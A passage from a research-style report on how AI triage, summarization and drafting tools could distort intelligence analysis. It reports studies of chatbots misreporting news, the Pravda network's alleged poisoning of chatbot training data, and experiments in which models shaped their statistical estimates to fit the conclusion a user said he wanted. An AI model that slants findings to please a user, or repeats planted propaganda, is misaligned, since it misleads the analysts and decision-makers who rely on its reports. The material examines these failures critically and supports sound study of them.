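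The gain depends on the scores being informative. The reviewer can check only 1,000 of the other 900,000 items, and even if she finds nothing in that sample, there could still be about 2,700 misses. If the model gives very low scores to an important kind of message, she is less likely to see one than if she had sampled the whole pile evenly.

Some lawyers also want to sample the documents that people have already read. Douglas Forrest, an executive at a legal search company who advises plaintiffs, argues for this in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his hypothetical example, an elusion test alone puts recall at 76 percent. Recall drops to 37 percent once he accounts for the many relevant documents that human reviewers wrongly rejected. Forrest has a professional interest in stricter checks, but he reports that courts in two large American cases, one about Uber and the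 other about insulin prices, also refused to rely on an elusion sample alone.

ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 working paper by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave that reports the same gap in a real case. An elusion test found nothing relevant in the discard pile, which implied 100 percent recall. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had classified each document, and found recall of 64 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to contract reviewers who had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. The software then trained further on those labels. In the same way, an intelligence analyst who wrongly dismisses an intercept could cause a triage model to discard similar ones later.

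Losses also compound when a collection passes through several filters. Forrest points out that if search terms catch half of the relevant documents and a model finds 70 percent of those, only 35 percent are left. An agency that measured only the model would report that it had found 70 percent. Intercepts may pass through at least as many stages, since a listening post has to choose what to record before any model scores it.

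### What a model is likely to miss

If a triage model dropped relevant items at random, the analyst would see fewer items but a similar mix. With 900 of 1,000 items, she would probably reach the same conclusion as she would with all of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly argue that random exclusions from training data mainly make results less certain, while systematic exclusions can bias them.

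The misses are likely to be systematic because a model learns from past cases which items are relevant. For example, if a missile brigade has always moved its launchers by rail, the relevant calls in the training data will be full of references to stations and freight cars. If the brigade switches to civilian trucks, its calls about drivers and parking may look like ordinary commerce. The model can give them low scores even if it has an excellent record on rail movements.

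Unfamiliar vocabulary has a similar effect. A new code word has no history of appearing in relevant items, and speech recognition may already have garbled it. An adversary can also try to evade the model without knowing how it works. Officers who suspect that certain words attract attention can avoid them, or put them in many harmless messages to fill up a fixed quota.

This argument is based on how models learn and lacks direct evidence from intelligence collection. It also applies less strongly to some systems. A model that represents the meaning of a text may link trucks and trains because they can serve the same purpose. Engineers can also build models to look for anomalies. NGA lists the search for unknown behaviors at unknown locations among the aims of ASPEN, its program to modernize imagery analysis. But most unusual activity is innocent, so an anomaly detector still needs a way to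 select which anomalies an analyst should review.

If the argument is right, analysts in an AI-free channel lose the very material they would need to disagree. Suppose the 900 forwarded items suggest a routine exercise, and 30 of the missing 100 are about the trucks. Both channels would probably report an exercise. The AI-free analysts might be more willing to question that view, but they would lack the evidence to do so.

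### How analysts' clicks can narrow the selection

Some triage designs retrain the model on how analysts respond to the items they receive. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from about 2020 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed tools that would learn each analyst's preferences and recommend reports much as an online store recommends products. It suggested that this learning could extend across teams and agencies.

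Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, describes how a system that selects reports for an analyst could, over many rounds, narrow its selection around what she already believes. The system treats her clicks as a sign of relevance, so it selects more reports like the ones she opened. What she reads also shapes her view of what is important, which affects her next clicks.

Her colleagues' clicks also affect what she sees. People tend to open items near the top of a list even when lower ones are just as relevant, and recommenders often rank an item higher for others after one person opens it. A report that happens to get more clicks early on can keep rising until a whole community of analysts is reading it.

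This loop can affect an AI-free channel even if its members never click on anything. If the channel receives the same selection as the AI-assisted channel, and only the AI-assisted analysts' clicks train the model, its members will read material selected according to what their colleagues found interesting.

Stray thinks a slower feedback loop may have greater consequences. Analysts help decide what agencies collect, so if they view a problem narrowly, agencies can keep pointing satellites and listening posts at the same places. Agencies may then never collect the evidence against that view, and searching the discarded material could not recover it. He cites Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar argued that policymakers kept urging agencies to look in certain places, and that the number of resulting reports made the problem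 there seem bigger than it was. That happened without a recommender system, but automation could tie collection more closely to analysis. NGA plans a service that will continuously offer options to the managers who task its satellites.

Stray's paper argues from other researchers' simulations and reports no experiment of its own. In those simulations, users consumed an ever narrower range of material or split into groups that consumed different things. The effect appeared under several designs, but the simulations typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Stray acknowledges that causal evidence from real systems is scarce. Studies that paid people to stay off social media found that polarization fell in some settings and rose in others. He cites no measurement of the loop among intelligence analysts, who are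 supposed to look for contrary evidence and may be less susceptible than ordinary users.

Stray's main remedy is to give the system a measure of quality that doesn't depend on clicks. People would grade a sample of its output, perhaps with the existing scale for judging whether intelligence reports meet American analytic standards. Since skilled grading is expensive, engineers could train another model to predict the grades and use its predictions in the ranking, as YouTube and Facebook do with user surveys. He expects less from settings that let analysts adjust the selection, because few people use such settings and people are usually unaware of their own biases.

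Grading would probably weaken the loop, but graders who see only the system's selections can't tell what it left out, so they would also need to grade some discarded items.

### How a ranked list affects the reader

Ranking can also influence an analyst's judgment of the items that reach her. Some of the best evidence comes from fingerprint examiners, so it applies to intelligence only by analogy. Police computers compare a print from a crime scene with a database and give the examiner a ranked list of candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, inserted altered lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study.

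The first experiment used 160 crime-scene prints and lists of 10 or 20 candidates. Most lists contained no matching print. In the others, the researchers put the match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or in last place. The examiners had to judge every candidate, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

The examiners failed to identify about 27 percent of the matching prints. The position of the match made no significant difference overall, with error rates of 26 percent at both the top and the bottom of the list and slightly higher in between. But examiners spent longer on a matching print when it came first, and they made more errors when they worked quickly. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match if it was lower down the list. They seldom declared a false match, but when they did, it was usually with one of the first two candidates, sometimes even though the true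 match was further down.

The finding about missed matches is the weaker of the two. In a third experiment, which also altered the computer's scores, position again had no significant overall effect on misses, and the relationship between speed, position and errors was partly reversed.

In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a suspect's photo with three faces that a program had supposedly selected, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. Participants rated a face with a score of 98 as more similar to the suspect than a face with a score of 84 (an average of 4.2 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale), but they were about equally likely to pick either as the culprit. The participants were members of the public, and most did badly on an attention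 check, so the result is weak evidence about trained analysts.

Rank may matter more for intelligence analysts than for the fingerprint examiners, because analysts can stop reading when they run out of time. An agency could shuffle the analysts' queues and hide the scores. Dror and Wertheim note that shuffling fingerprint lists would be simple, but they want more research first because an accurate ranking also helps examiners direct their effort. The case for shuffling is stronger in an AI-free channel, where analysts are supposed to form their own view of what matters, though they would still read only the items the model had forwarded.

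### Whether people would sort better

An agency can't stop sorting. If an analyst needs 30 seconds to judge an item, a million items would take more than 8,300 hours, or a day's work for about a thousand people. CSIS wrote around 2020 that analysts were already receiving far more intelligence than they could process. Without a model, people would have to choose what to read by source, keyword or instinct, and most of the collection would still go unread.

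Human sorters also miss things, get tired and have favorite sources. NSA staff chose the six reports in the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin chronology, and the Redgrave reviewers rejected relevant documents that software had shown them. CSIS suggested that AI could broaden the view of analysts who trust a small set of sources by surfacing reports they had missed or discounted.

Recall figures for language models are easier to find outside intelligence. Researchers who write systematic reviews try to gather every relevant study on a question, so they also have to pick a few useful items from a large number. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to screen titles and abstracts for one review. Among 8,277 studies, the model found 91 percent of those a human had marked for inclusion and rejected 86 percent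 of the others.

That recall is close to the figure in the worked example, but the model let through many more irrelevant items. At the same error rates, it would forward about 137,000 of a million items, nearly seven times as many as in the example. A larger model might do better, since this one had only 1.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. But the researchers had trained it for this review, and an agency can't train a model on behavior it has never seen.

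The model also gave identical answers each time the researchers ran it. Consistency makes a system easier to audit, but it also means both channels would repeat the same errors, as with a shared translation model.

A fair comparison of people and models would start with a random sample of unsorted collection. Several experts would read every item and agree on which ones were relevant. The model and a group of human sorters would then choose from the same items, with the same limit on how many they could forward. This is again difficult because relevant items are rare. In the example, a sample of 30,000 items would contain about 30 relevant ones, and if the model found 27, its true recall could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent.

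Past crises would be an easier source of evidence. Once an agency knows how a crisis turned out, it can identify the items that would have given warning, have a model sort the collection from that period, and compare the model's selection with what analysts received at the time. The model's training data would have to end before the crisis began. The agency could also plant test messages that use new vocabulary or disguise their subject, and count how many get through each kind of sorting.

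Anyone comparing the two methods should also record which items each one misses. Suppose the model misses 100 of the 1,000 relevant items and human sorters miss 250, with 30 items missed by both. The human sorters have lower recall, but they would find 70 items that the model discarded. An AI-free channel supplied by those sorters would therefore contain evidence that the AI-assisted channel lacked, even though it would receive less relevant material.

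## AI-summarized and AI-written open sources

AI can affect open sources at two points. An agency's tool, such as the CIA's OSIRIS, may summarize genuine articles, posts and broadcasts. Analysts in an AI-free channel can avoid the tool's influence by reading the originals, which are usually public. But models may also have written or translated the originals before any agency collected them, and analysts who give up the summarizing tool will still read that text.

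### What a summary leaves out

A tool that condenses forty articles into two paragraphs has to drop nearly everything, so the quality of the summary depends on what it keeps. Qualifications such as "may" or "according to one official" can disappear, as they do in translation. When several articles describe the same event, the tool tends to merge them into one account, and the reader can no longer tell which article supplied which detail. An article that contradicts the other 39 may get half a sentence or nothing, even if its reporter was the only one at the scene.

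In an invented case, a news agency's reporter in a port city quotes a dockworker as saying the navy has taken over three ferries, perhaps for a rescue drill. Five outlets pick up the story. A national newspaper prints the agency's report and credits it. A website rewrites the report and puts the credit in the last line. Another translates that version and drops the credit. A broadcaster cites "press reports", and a columnist who has seen the broadcaster's page asks whether an invasion is coming. The port's local paper quotes the ferry company's manager, who says all three ferries are in dry dock for repairs.

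The tool's summary reads, "Multiple sources report that the navy has requisitioned three ferries, raising fears of an invasion." It omits the dockworker, the rescue drill and the manager.

Suppose the analyst had put the chance that the navy was taking ferries at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a dockworker is three times as likely to make this claim if it is true as if it is false. His report therefore raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Five independent reports of the same quality would triple the odds five times, to 243 to 9, or 96 percent. But the five articles all repeat one man's claim, so the right figure is still 25 percent, and lower once she accounts for the manager's denial.

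A tired human digest writer could make the same mistake. A careful reader of the original articles would have a good chance of catching it, because two of them credit the agency and the others repeat the same details, but the summary leaves out those clues.

### How often AI assistants misreport the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, provides the most detailed measurement of such errors. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants answered in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists rated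 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31 percent of answers, such as a cited page that didn't contain the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent, and significant problems with missing context in 14 percent. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12 percent had significant errors in the quotations. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to any of the broadcaster's articles.

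Some of the sourcing problems reflect how a consumer product displays links, so they may not carry over to an agency's tool. Errors in reporting what a cited article says are more relevant. In the study, 464 answers had significant factual errors, not counting misquotations. In 288 of them, or about 11 percent of all answers, the assistant misreported an article by the journalist's own organization while citing it as a source. Assistants presumably misreported other outlets' articles too, but this count excludes those errors.

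Many of the errors would matter in an intelligence digest. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. Such errors are especially dangerous in a crisis, when the order of events can show who acted first.

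When a Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject from that broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An analyst who read only the answer would mistake a lack of coverage for a denial.

The assistants also refused to answer only 0.5 percent of all the questions in the study, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC round. If a digest never mentions a gap, an analyst has no reason to look for more evidence.

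These rates describe free products that had to search the web as well as summarize what they found. An agency's tool could use a stronger model and a curated collection. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But they didn't choose the questions to be difficult, and they lifted technical blocks on their websites so the assistants could read their articles. They checked each significant problem before counting it. The study didn't compare the assistants' answers with human-written ones, so it can't show whether a human digest would contain fewer errors.

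### When a limited finding becomes a general one

Summaries can also make a claim broader than the evidence supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the scientific texts they summarized. A typical overgeneralization would turn "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients".

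Most of the models broadened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so an agency can't assume an upgrade will solve the problem. Among other remedies, the researchers suggest lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

News articles differ from scientific papers, so the rates apply to intelligence only by analogy. But the same loss could easily occur in a press digest. A local report that the army has canceled leave at one base might become "the army has canceled leave", which is a much stronger sign of war.

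### What tests of newer systems found

The BBC's own results suggest assistants were improving. Among answers its journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. In July 2026, the EBU called for rules on AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the call, still relied on the 2025 figures. Other groups have since tested newer chatbots, but with different questions and methods.

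In May 2026, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, released results from putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error and that 35 percent of those on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. Forum AI also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, relaying The Japan Times, reports that a later test of eight chatbots found errors in nearly 40 percent of election answers. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers in the May study and has a business interest in showing that companies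 need outside evaluation. Its figures are therefore weaker evidence than the journalists' ratings, but they don't suggest that newer models have solved the problem.

The ChatEurope project, run by a group of European media partners, is closer to what an agency might build. Its chatbot answers questions only from a curated collection of the partners' articles and links to its sources. The team started with the fastest language model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, according to ChatEurope (2026). A slower, more capable model did markedly better. The chatbot did best when a question named a topic, place and period, and was more likely to use articles from the wrong period when the question was general. This is the team's own account and gives no error rate. It suggests that a curated collection helps with source quality but doesn't prevent omissions.

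A summary can also omit a warning attached to its source. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked chatbots in French for news from Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions. Some systems found pages mentioning the sanctions but did not always warn the user. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată*, a Romanian account of the test, notes that the prompts explicitly requested these outlets. The test therefore doesn't show how often their content appears in ordinary use.

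Analysts in an AI-free channel can avoid all of these errors by reading the articles themselves, if they have the time and know the languages. Forty articles at three minutes each take two hours. Following the links in a digest is quicker, but they lead only to articles the tool cited. In the ferry example, the links would not lead the analyst to the local paper's interview with the manager.

### Articles that models wrote

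Reading original articles instead of AI summaries doesn't keep AI out of the analysis if a model wrote the articles. An outlet may use a model to rewrite a wire report, translate a story or draft an article from a press release, and the reader often sees only the outlet's name. An analyst who avoids AI then gets the model's choice of words and emphasis in what looks like an ordinary article. A local story that a website has machine-translated has all the problems of a machine-translated intercept, and the analyst may not know it was translated.

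The problem can occur without propaganda. *AI Is Transforming Podcasts, but Listeners Still Prefer Humans* (White, 2026), a media newsletter, lists a Courrier international story about a German media group that was replacing journalists with AI while errors accumulated. One company is weak evidence about the wider press, but it shows that the problem can reach outlets an analyst would normally treat as journalism.

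AI authorship matters more for some uses of a source than for others. A foreign ministry's statement is evidence of the ministry's official position even if a model drafted it, but an eyewitness report is useful only if someone saw the events it describes. An analyst who knows that a model drafted an article should therefore ask whether a person observed the events in it, and who that person was.

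### Estimating how much text is machine-written

Researchers can estimate the machine-written share of news or web pages by running a large sample through a detector, a program that classifies text by its statistical patterns. Detectors miss some machine-written articles and wrongly flag some human-written ones, so the share they flag can differ greatly from the true share.

Suppose a detector correctly flags a share *s* of machine-written articles and wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written ones. If it flags a share *q* of the whole sample, the true machine-written share is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The table applies this formula to an invented sample in which the detector flags 12 percent of the articles.

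| Machine-written articles caught | Human-written articles wrongly flagged | True machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 21% |

A published percentage of machine-written articles is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates on the same kind of text. The same result could mean that one article in forty is machine-written or that one in five is.

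Researchers can estimate the detector's false alarm rate by testing it on articles from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because people wrote nearly all of them. Estimating how many machine-written articles it misses is harder, because they would need examples from current models, including examples that editors had reworked. They would also have to decide how to count an article that a person reported and a model translated.

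Even an accurate estimate of the share of the web written by AI might be a poor guide to how much AI-written text an analyst reads. Counting pages gives an unread spam site as much weight as a major newspaper if both publish the same number of pages. An agency would learn more by sampling the articles its own analysts had opened.

Detectors are also poorly suited to filtering articles for an AI-free channel. Suppose 50 articles in 1,000 are machine-written, and the detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would remove 45 machine-written articles and about 48 human-written ones, and let five machine-written articles through. The detector is usually an AI model too, so the channel's contents would again depend on a model's output.

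### The Pravda network dispute

Some machine-processed text is produced to spread propaganda. The Pravda network, which has no connection to the Russian newspaper of that name, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. That averages about 66 articles per site per day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. An analyst who found the same claim on several of these sites could mistake it for independent local reporting.

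Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Its researchers named the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models, and made their case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The next month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that appeared to confirm the danger. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on 15 false narratives from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

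Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives from Manchester and Bern. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) cites these figures and describes its author's quick check of two of NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false.

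The two studies differed in their questions and chatbots, which could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network had spread, so its 33 percent rate doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general. Timing may also have mattered, because once NewsGuard had publicized the false claims, a chatbot that searched the web could find articles debunking them. Alyukov and colleagues included some of NewsGuard's prompts, and their appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* shows no links to the network in answers to one of them, about a claim that Zelensky had banned the Truth Social platform.

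The disagreement is also about causes. In the grooming account, the network's articles enter a model's training data and change what it presents as true. Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have published little about. A chatbot searching the web for these subjects finds mostly Kremlin-linked pages. They describe their study as small and preliminary. NewsGuard's audit can't settle the question either, because it examined chatbots' answers, not their training data. A link to a Pravda page suggests the chatbot found it in a search, but a false claim without a link could have come from a search or from training data.

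A later case fits the data-void explanation well. In autumn 2026, NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate, based on a video probably altered with AI. After fact-checkers widely debunked the video, the same tools cited the fact-checks, UA.News reports. Microsoft said that reliable information had been scarce when NewsGuard first tested Copilot. The tools probably changed their answers because their searches found new pages, since retraining a model typically takes much longer. This doesn't rule out grooming in other cases. Lawfare, a national security publication, treats data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems as separate problems that can both occur.

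An agency would need different remedies for the two problems. It could keep known propaganda sites out of its tool's searches, but in the press freedom group's test, Mistral's chatbot turned up sanctioned material on other platforms. Blocking sites would not remove a falsehood that a model had learned in training.

Data voids may be a bigger problem for intelligence analysts than for the public, because analysts often study obscure officers, remote bases and events that began an hour ago. The AI-free channel faces the same shortage of reliable pages, and its search engine may do no better than a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on an experiment with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Chatbots correctly debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and exposed users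 to unchallenged falsehoods less often than traditional search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines. An analyst trained to evaluate sources might well do better with a list of links than an ordinary user would. Still, banning chatbots could expose the AI-free channel to more propaganda if its analysts switch to a search engine.

### Sources that AI has touched less

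Articles from before November 2022 are the easiest written sources to keep largely free of generated text, although machine translation was already common by then and some outlets used software to turn sports scores or company results into short articles. These older articles can show how a missile brigade behaved during earlier exercises or what a leader used to say about a disputed island, but they can't cover the present crisis. Websites can change an old page without changing its date, so analysts need a copy that a library or agency saved at the time. If a model ranks the archive's search results, the analyst again depends on machine triage.

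Original recordings of speeches and broadcasts preserve the hesitation and tone that a transcript loses. Using them requires analysts who know the language, and an hour of audio takes at least an hour to hear. A recording may also be fake, as the video about the Texas candidate probably was. An agency that records a foreign broadcast directly can be confident that the station aired it, but the presenter may be reading a script that a model wrote.

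An analyst who conducts her own interviews can ask people how they know something, which she can't do with an article. She could phone the ferry manager and ask whether he had seen the ships in dry dock that morning. But she is unlikely to be able to phone the commander of a foreign missile brigade, and the people she can reach may know little or want to mislead her. They may also be repeating something a chatbot told them. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as cited by Advanced Television, found that 10 percent of respondents used AI chatbots for news. Her notes should therefore separate what each person saw from what they read or heard elsewhere.

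## Reports that colleagues drafted with AI

An analyst who doubts a press summary can look up the articles behind it, but when she reads a colleague's report for his judgment, she has no earlier version of that judgment to consult. If a model wrote the first draft, even the colleague may not know which of the report's ideas he would have had on his own.

### How one report becomes evidence for another

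Analysts rely on other offices' finished reports for subjects they don't cover. Someone who follows a country's navy, for example, reads and cites reports on its economy, leadership and missile forces instead of repeating that work. Offices also influence one another's reports before publication through a step called coordination, in which an author sends a draft to units that cover related subjects and negotiates the wording with them. An AI-free channel could stay out of those negotiations, but it would still need reports on subjects its own members don't know.

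In an invented case, an analyst in the AI-assisted channel has nine items about the coastal missile brigade. Several mention fuel deliveries, two satellite images show trucks lined up at the depot, and an informant says the brigade's barracks failed a safety inspection. The analyst thinks the brigade is heading for its launch sites. He asks a drafting tool, similar to the AI "coworkers" the CIA plans, for a key judgment explaining why the brigade is preparing to deploy. The model writes, "The brigade is very likely preparing to deploy to its launch sites within days, in response to the allied naval exercise."

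He edits the sentence carefully. He checks the fuel and the trucks against his sources, changes "very likely" to "likely", and replaces "within days" with "in the coming weeks". His reviewer and two other offices approve it. A third office, which covers shipping, then cites it in its own report: "With the brigade preparing to deploy in response to the exercise, ferry operators should expect closures."

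An analyst in the AI-free channel reads both reports. She concludes that a colleague who has watched this brigade for years believes it is reacting to the exercise. He would now agree, but he had not connected the brigade's behavior to the exercise until he read the model's draft.

The facts about fuel and trucks reached her intact, because the author could check them. But she also received a selection of hypotheses, and neither report mentions that the brigade might be moving out of condemned barracks. Because the move is framed as a reaction to foreigners, she is likely to search for messages about the exercise and unlikely to search for building contracts.

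The confidence language changed twice. The author adjusted the model's "very likely" instead of choosing a word from scratch, and the shipping office dropped "likely". The omission of the informant's remark about the barracks is the hardest change for her to notice. The model left the remark out of the supporting text because it didn't fit the judgment, and the author didn't notice it was missing.

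### Pfaff's argument that AI acts upstream

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, before they have a conclusion that anyone could check. In her account, earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data more quickly, and people still worked out what it meant. Generative AI affects analysts' thinking earlier because it can also propose hypotheses, select the main arguments and write the narrative.

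Human collaborators also influence one another in this way. Pfaff thinks a model's influence differs because analysts can bring it into their reasoning repeatedly, with the same tendencies each time and on a much larger scale. She draws on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking happens across people, tools and documents as well as inside people's minds.

Pfaff expects several harms. Analysts may give a fluent draft too much weight, or accept it uncritically when they are busy. They may drift toward the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may lose the conversations with mentors that teach them judgment.

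She makes five recommendations:

- Agencies should require analysts to mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used.
- They should reinforce or require dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that keep people at the center of the analysis.
- They should combine several AI models with human judgment, so that the tools don't push everyone toward the same answer.
- They should train analysts to recognize models' errors, biases and overconfidence.
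- They should keep audit logs and conduct reviews that trace the part AI played in mistaken assessments.

The first recommendation would help the AI-free analyst most directly, because it could give her information about the report she is reading. In the brigade case, the prompt would have shown that the author asked why the brigade was preparing to deploy, not whether it was. The other four recommendations mainly concern the people who use the tools.

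Pfaff's essay is an argument, and she reports no data on how analysts' hypotheses change when they use AI. She bases her claim that models cannot reason partly on chatbots' descriptions of themselves, which are poor evidence. But her argument about framing doesn't depend on that claim, and other researchers have tested parts of the argument.

### What a leading request does to a draft

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, examined what happens when a user tells a model which conclusion he wants. They created data on prices at 50 imaginary hospitals before and after a merger. By design, prices eventually rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and didn't respond to the merger in the other three, for an average increase of about 4.2 percent.

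The researchers gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show" and named a conclusion, either that hospitals raise prices or that they don't. The researchers repeated each request 15 or 30 times, then ran the whole test again with the hospitals relabeled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

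To measure how much the request changed a model's estimates, they compared its estimates under the neutral request and the request to show no increase. A drop from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, for example, would count as a three-quarters reduction. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to reduce their estimates by the largest share. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted none. Requests to show an increase generally raised the leading models' estimates. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test and may behave differently.

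Some of the slant came from choices that a reviewer would approve. The merger's effect on prices built up gradually, so a good analysis had to allow for a delay. Few models did, and those were mostly leading models that had been asked to show an increase. Allowing for the delay can make the effect look larger. A reviewer who checked that step would find a sound method and might not ask why the model had used it only when it suited the user.

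One objection is that a model asked to show something is only following instructions. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model can adapt its presentation to the user's goal, but the size of the effect should depend only on the data. Whichever view is right, a later reader who sees the result but not the request will take it for a neutral finding. This problem is especially likely with drafts, because an author has usually reached a conclusion before asking for one.

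The test involved statistics with a known answer, and Allen and Peterson don't claim that models behave the same way in less structured judgments, which make up much of intelligence analysis. They suggest asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the brigade analyst had also asked for the strongest argument that the brigade was not deploying, the model might well have used the informant's remark about the barracks.

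### How a draft changes its author's mind

Authors may not reliably notice and remove the slant in a draft, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why. It found that people who write with AI suggestions search their own memory less for ideas and spend more effort evaluating and elaborating on those suggestions. The brigade analyst worked this way when he improved the model's sentence without first writing one himself.

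In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues measured how AI writing suggestions affect people's opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue that social media is either good or bad. These participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

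Participants whose assistant was slanted toward one side were about twice as likely to argue that side as participants who wrote alone. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant, so they were not simply accepting suggestions to finish sooner. The slant affected people who wrote quickly more, but it also affected those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences.

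In a survey afterward, 45 percent of those who had written with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Both effects were small, but they came from a single task that took about six minutes.

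Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already shared the assistant's view, 10 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. An author who asks a model to support his own conclusion is in the same position as the people who already agreed with the assistant.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardized tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Several researchers worked on both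 studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

All of these experiments used short suggestions that appeared as people typed. A drafting tool might have a stronger influence, since *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions affected opinions more. But the experiments also used deliberately one-sided models, and few participants had studied the questions professionally. An analyst with ten years' experience of one brigade may be harder to sway.

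### Errors that outlast the tool

An author may carry a model's errors into work he does without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI gave some of them correct advice on 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

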